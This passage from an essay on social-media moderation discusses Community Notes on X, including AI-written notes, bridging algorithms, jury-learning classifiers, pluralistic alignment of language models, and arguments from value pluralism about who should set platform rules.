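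But notes arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a post typically gets half its reposts within about 6.25 hours. If reposting slows at a steady rate, about 87% of reposts have already happened when the note appears. Cutting the remaining reposts by 46% would prevent only about 6% of the total. This is a rough estimate, because the widest-spreading posts may attract notes sooner, but it shows how a note can nearly halve later reposts and still have little effect on a post's total spread.

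Most notes never appear. In 2026, Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reported that 10.9% were visible on X. A few of the others are bad, and some appeal to only one side, but a shortage of raters is a large part of the problem. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health never received enough votes for a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, which may discourage volunteers from writing more.

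#### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025. A few months earlier, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the principle that people and language models may both write notes, but only people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that by September 2026 the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%. X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 while using only 22% of the ratings. It saves volunteers' time partly by withdrawing notes that get poor early ratings.

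Outside evidence on the quality of AI notes is mostly favourable. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with notes by people on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. Yet X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

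That seems to contradict a finding by R Street, a free-market think tank, that AI notes were about twice as likely as human ones to appear. But R Street included every human note, many of them on posts that few people saw. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, where the human notes had usually been written first and had collected about twice as many ratings. Both results are consistent with AI notes being at least as good as human ones but needing ratings sooner.

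Adding people to the writing process hasn't solved this. Since February 2026, X has also offered notes that Grok drafts and volunteers help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes and found that volunteers' suggestions improved them, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, again because too few people rated them.

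The shift to AI gives the owner a new way to influence the system, because the Community Writer uses Grok models. Raters can reject a slanted note, but they can't approve one the program didn't write. There are safeguards: the company has published the program's code and prompts, other AI writers can compete with it, and people can write a note on any post. An auditor could also compare the posts the program skipped with those it corrected to see whether it skipped one party's false claims more often.

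#### Which disagreements count

X's formula places everyone on a single line, which roughly matches left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater two viewpoint numbers. The second number improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen. They interpret this number as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news media.

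This matters because two conservatives can disagree about whether to believe a health agency. If both find a note helpful, the note has bridged a real division, but scoring people on a single left-right line places them together and gives the note no credit. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X showed 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutions and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Andreou and Sirivianos don't conclude that X should have shown the rest, since some may be less helpful. Somebody at X has to decide which divisions a note must bridge, and requiring each additional one would probably make notes harder to publish.

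Requiring agreement also gives each camp a veto. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how the account Shadow of Ezra asked its Telegram channel's 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts "not helpful". The note lost its helpful status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove the campaign caused this, but journalists found at least twenty more similar appeals from that channel and one other.

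Bridging may keep a true statement from ever appearing if one camp refuses to accept it, and may leave a falsehood uncorrected if both camps believe it. It also does little for a small group that both camps dislike, and it doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, as the larger number of notes on Republicans' posts shows.

A note adds information but leaves the post up, so X still needs ordinary rules for threats and abuse. This also makes bridging easier to combine with other designs. Arora and colleagues built an experimental Bluesky labelling service that attaches X's notes to matching posts. Of 340 claims that had received notes on X, they found 140 on Bluesky too, and almost half of the matching posts appeared after a helpful note existed. Subscribers would get notes that X's opposing camps had approved, on a network where one of those camps has few members. But only 72.6% of the program's matches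 were correct in a test on the live stream of posts, and Bluesky's users would have had no say in the notes.

### Models of many judges

Developers usually train a classifier on labels combined by majority vote. If 60% of labellers call a joke harmless, the classifier learns that it is harmless, even if nearly everyone in the group it mocks disagrees. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues instead proposed a model that learns to predict how each labeller would judge a post. The platform chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men, and the model combines the jurors' predicted votes.

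Suppose the model predicts that 70% of people in the mocked group would call a joke abusive, compared with 30% of everyone else. The platform removes a post when at least 7 members of a 12-person jury object.

| Jury | Expected votes for "abusive" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 from the mocked group, 3 others | 7.2 | Removed |
| 6 from the mocked group, 6 others | 6.0 | Tied |
| 3 from the mocked group, 9 others | 4.8 | Left up |

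The classifier's decisions therefore depend on who is on the jury. When Gordon and colleagues asked people who moderate online communities to choose juries, their choices changed 14% of the decisions. Choosing a jury has an advantage over a hidden majority vote because a platform can publish the jury's composition and critics can argue about it. But the model only predicts what jurors would think, and no real juror sees the post. If the training data contain few Pentecostals, the model may base a Pentecostal juror's opinions on stereotypes.

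Taylor Sorensen and colleagues extended the question from classifiers to language models in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They distinguished three ways for a model to respond to disagreement:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
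- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers match those of a population. If 60% of people would say yes, it says yes 60% of the time.

Overton pluralism suits a chatbot that explains a controversy, or a note that gives context, but not a removal decision, because a moderation system can't both remove a post and leave it up. Steerable pluralism suits policy prompts and user-chosen filters. Distributional pluralism would be unfair if a platform applied it literally, because the platform would randomly remove some posts and leave identical ones up. A platform could better use it to tell a moderator that, for example, about 60% of people in a given country would call a post abusive, and leave the decision to the moderator.

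Sorensen and colleagues reported evidence that the usual training, which rewards answers people prefer, can make a model's answers match a population's answers less closely. Researchers have since tried to train for variety. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach one small model to give several viewpoints. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers. A single small model is cheaper to run, but its developers still have to choose the viewpoints it learns.

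A model that seems to follow an instruction may still be applying different values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models decide cases the way particular organisations want. In one field, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's reasoning. A platform that checked only the decisions could therefore choose a model that agreed with its policy on familiar posts for the wrong reasons and then departed from it on new ones.

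All three kinds of pluralism depend on whose opinions count. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines Overton pluralism as giving all *reasonable* perspectives, so somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that developers state whether they want to match a whole population, a country or a smaller group. That choice is difficult for a global platform, because a jury that represents all its users would judge a Slovak joke mostly by the opinions of people who don't speak Slovak.

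### Who still chooses

| Design | Who sets the target | What people get by default | Who sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many platforms | Each owner | The rules of whichever platform their contacts use | Legislatures and suppliers |
| User-chosen filters | Each user, from the filters on offer | The company's labels and settings | The company, and some governments |
| Bridging | Raters from opposing camps, under the company's formula | No note | The company, through its ordinary rules |
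| Models of many judges | Whoever selects the jury or population | The jury that the platform selects | Whoever decides which posts never go to the jury |

An owner can keep much of its power through the last two columns. If few users change their settings, a company that offers a hundred filters but sets a strict default has in effect chosen strict rules. Any default also favours someone, because a new user must see either the insult or the warning. A company can reduce this power by asking new users to choose, though many will accept the first option.

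### What value pluralism supports

Even if liberty and protection from abuse are both real goods with no single correct ranking, it doesn't follow that everyone should choose their own rules. Freedom to choose is itself only one good among several, and a pluralist could reasonably rank it below others, such as the shared life of a religious community. The British philosopher John Gray argued that pluralism supports peaceful coexistence among different ways of life, including some that aren't liberal. On that view, pluralism supports Frank's blanket ban on blasphemy as much as Bluesky's menu of filters.

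The missing premise is that people should be able to live by their own ranking where reasonably possible. Most people would probably accept this for what they read themselves. It is much less convincing for what they do to others, which is why personal filters suit swearing and nudity better than threats. William Galston, an American political theorist, defends a right to leave groups but argues that it means little unless people know about the alternatives and can take them up. On a social network, that would require published rules and a way to leave without losing one's contacts.

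Other decisions can't be made separately for each user. A post containing someone's address either stays up or comes down, so people who disagree need one rule. If no ranking of values is uniquely correct, they have a reason to negotiate that rule. Theocharis and colleagues found broad support for firm action against a dehumanising threat, which gives some hope that people can agree. But a negotiated rule depends on who takes part, and requiring agreement favours whatever rule is already in force.

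The argument for limiting any one party's power to choose the rules needs fewer assumptions. An owner who accepts pluralism can't claim the final say on the grounds that users who rank the values differently are wrong. The owner needs another reason, such as having built the site or having told people the rules before they joined. These reasons are weaker on a network that people feel they can't leave. In that case, pluralism supports giving users notice, appeals and some control over their own feeds.

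An owner could fairly argue that somebody has to decide, and that one person may do so more consistently than a committee. That is a reason to let the owner make decisions, but not to hide them or rule out appeals. Pluralism doesn't require a platform to negotiate every rule. A pluralist can still condemn death threats, so a platform can ban them without the agreement of the people who make them.

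A platform could combine the designs by using a common rule for threats and home addresses, personal settings for swearing and nudity, notes for misleading claims, and a jury with a published composition for disputed insults. Somebody would still have to decide which method applies to which post. Some users would treat "a man cannot become a woman" as an opinion that readers can filter out, others as a factual claim that needs a note, and others as abuse that the platform should remove. Choosing one of these methods would itself favour one side of the dispute.
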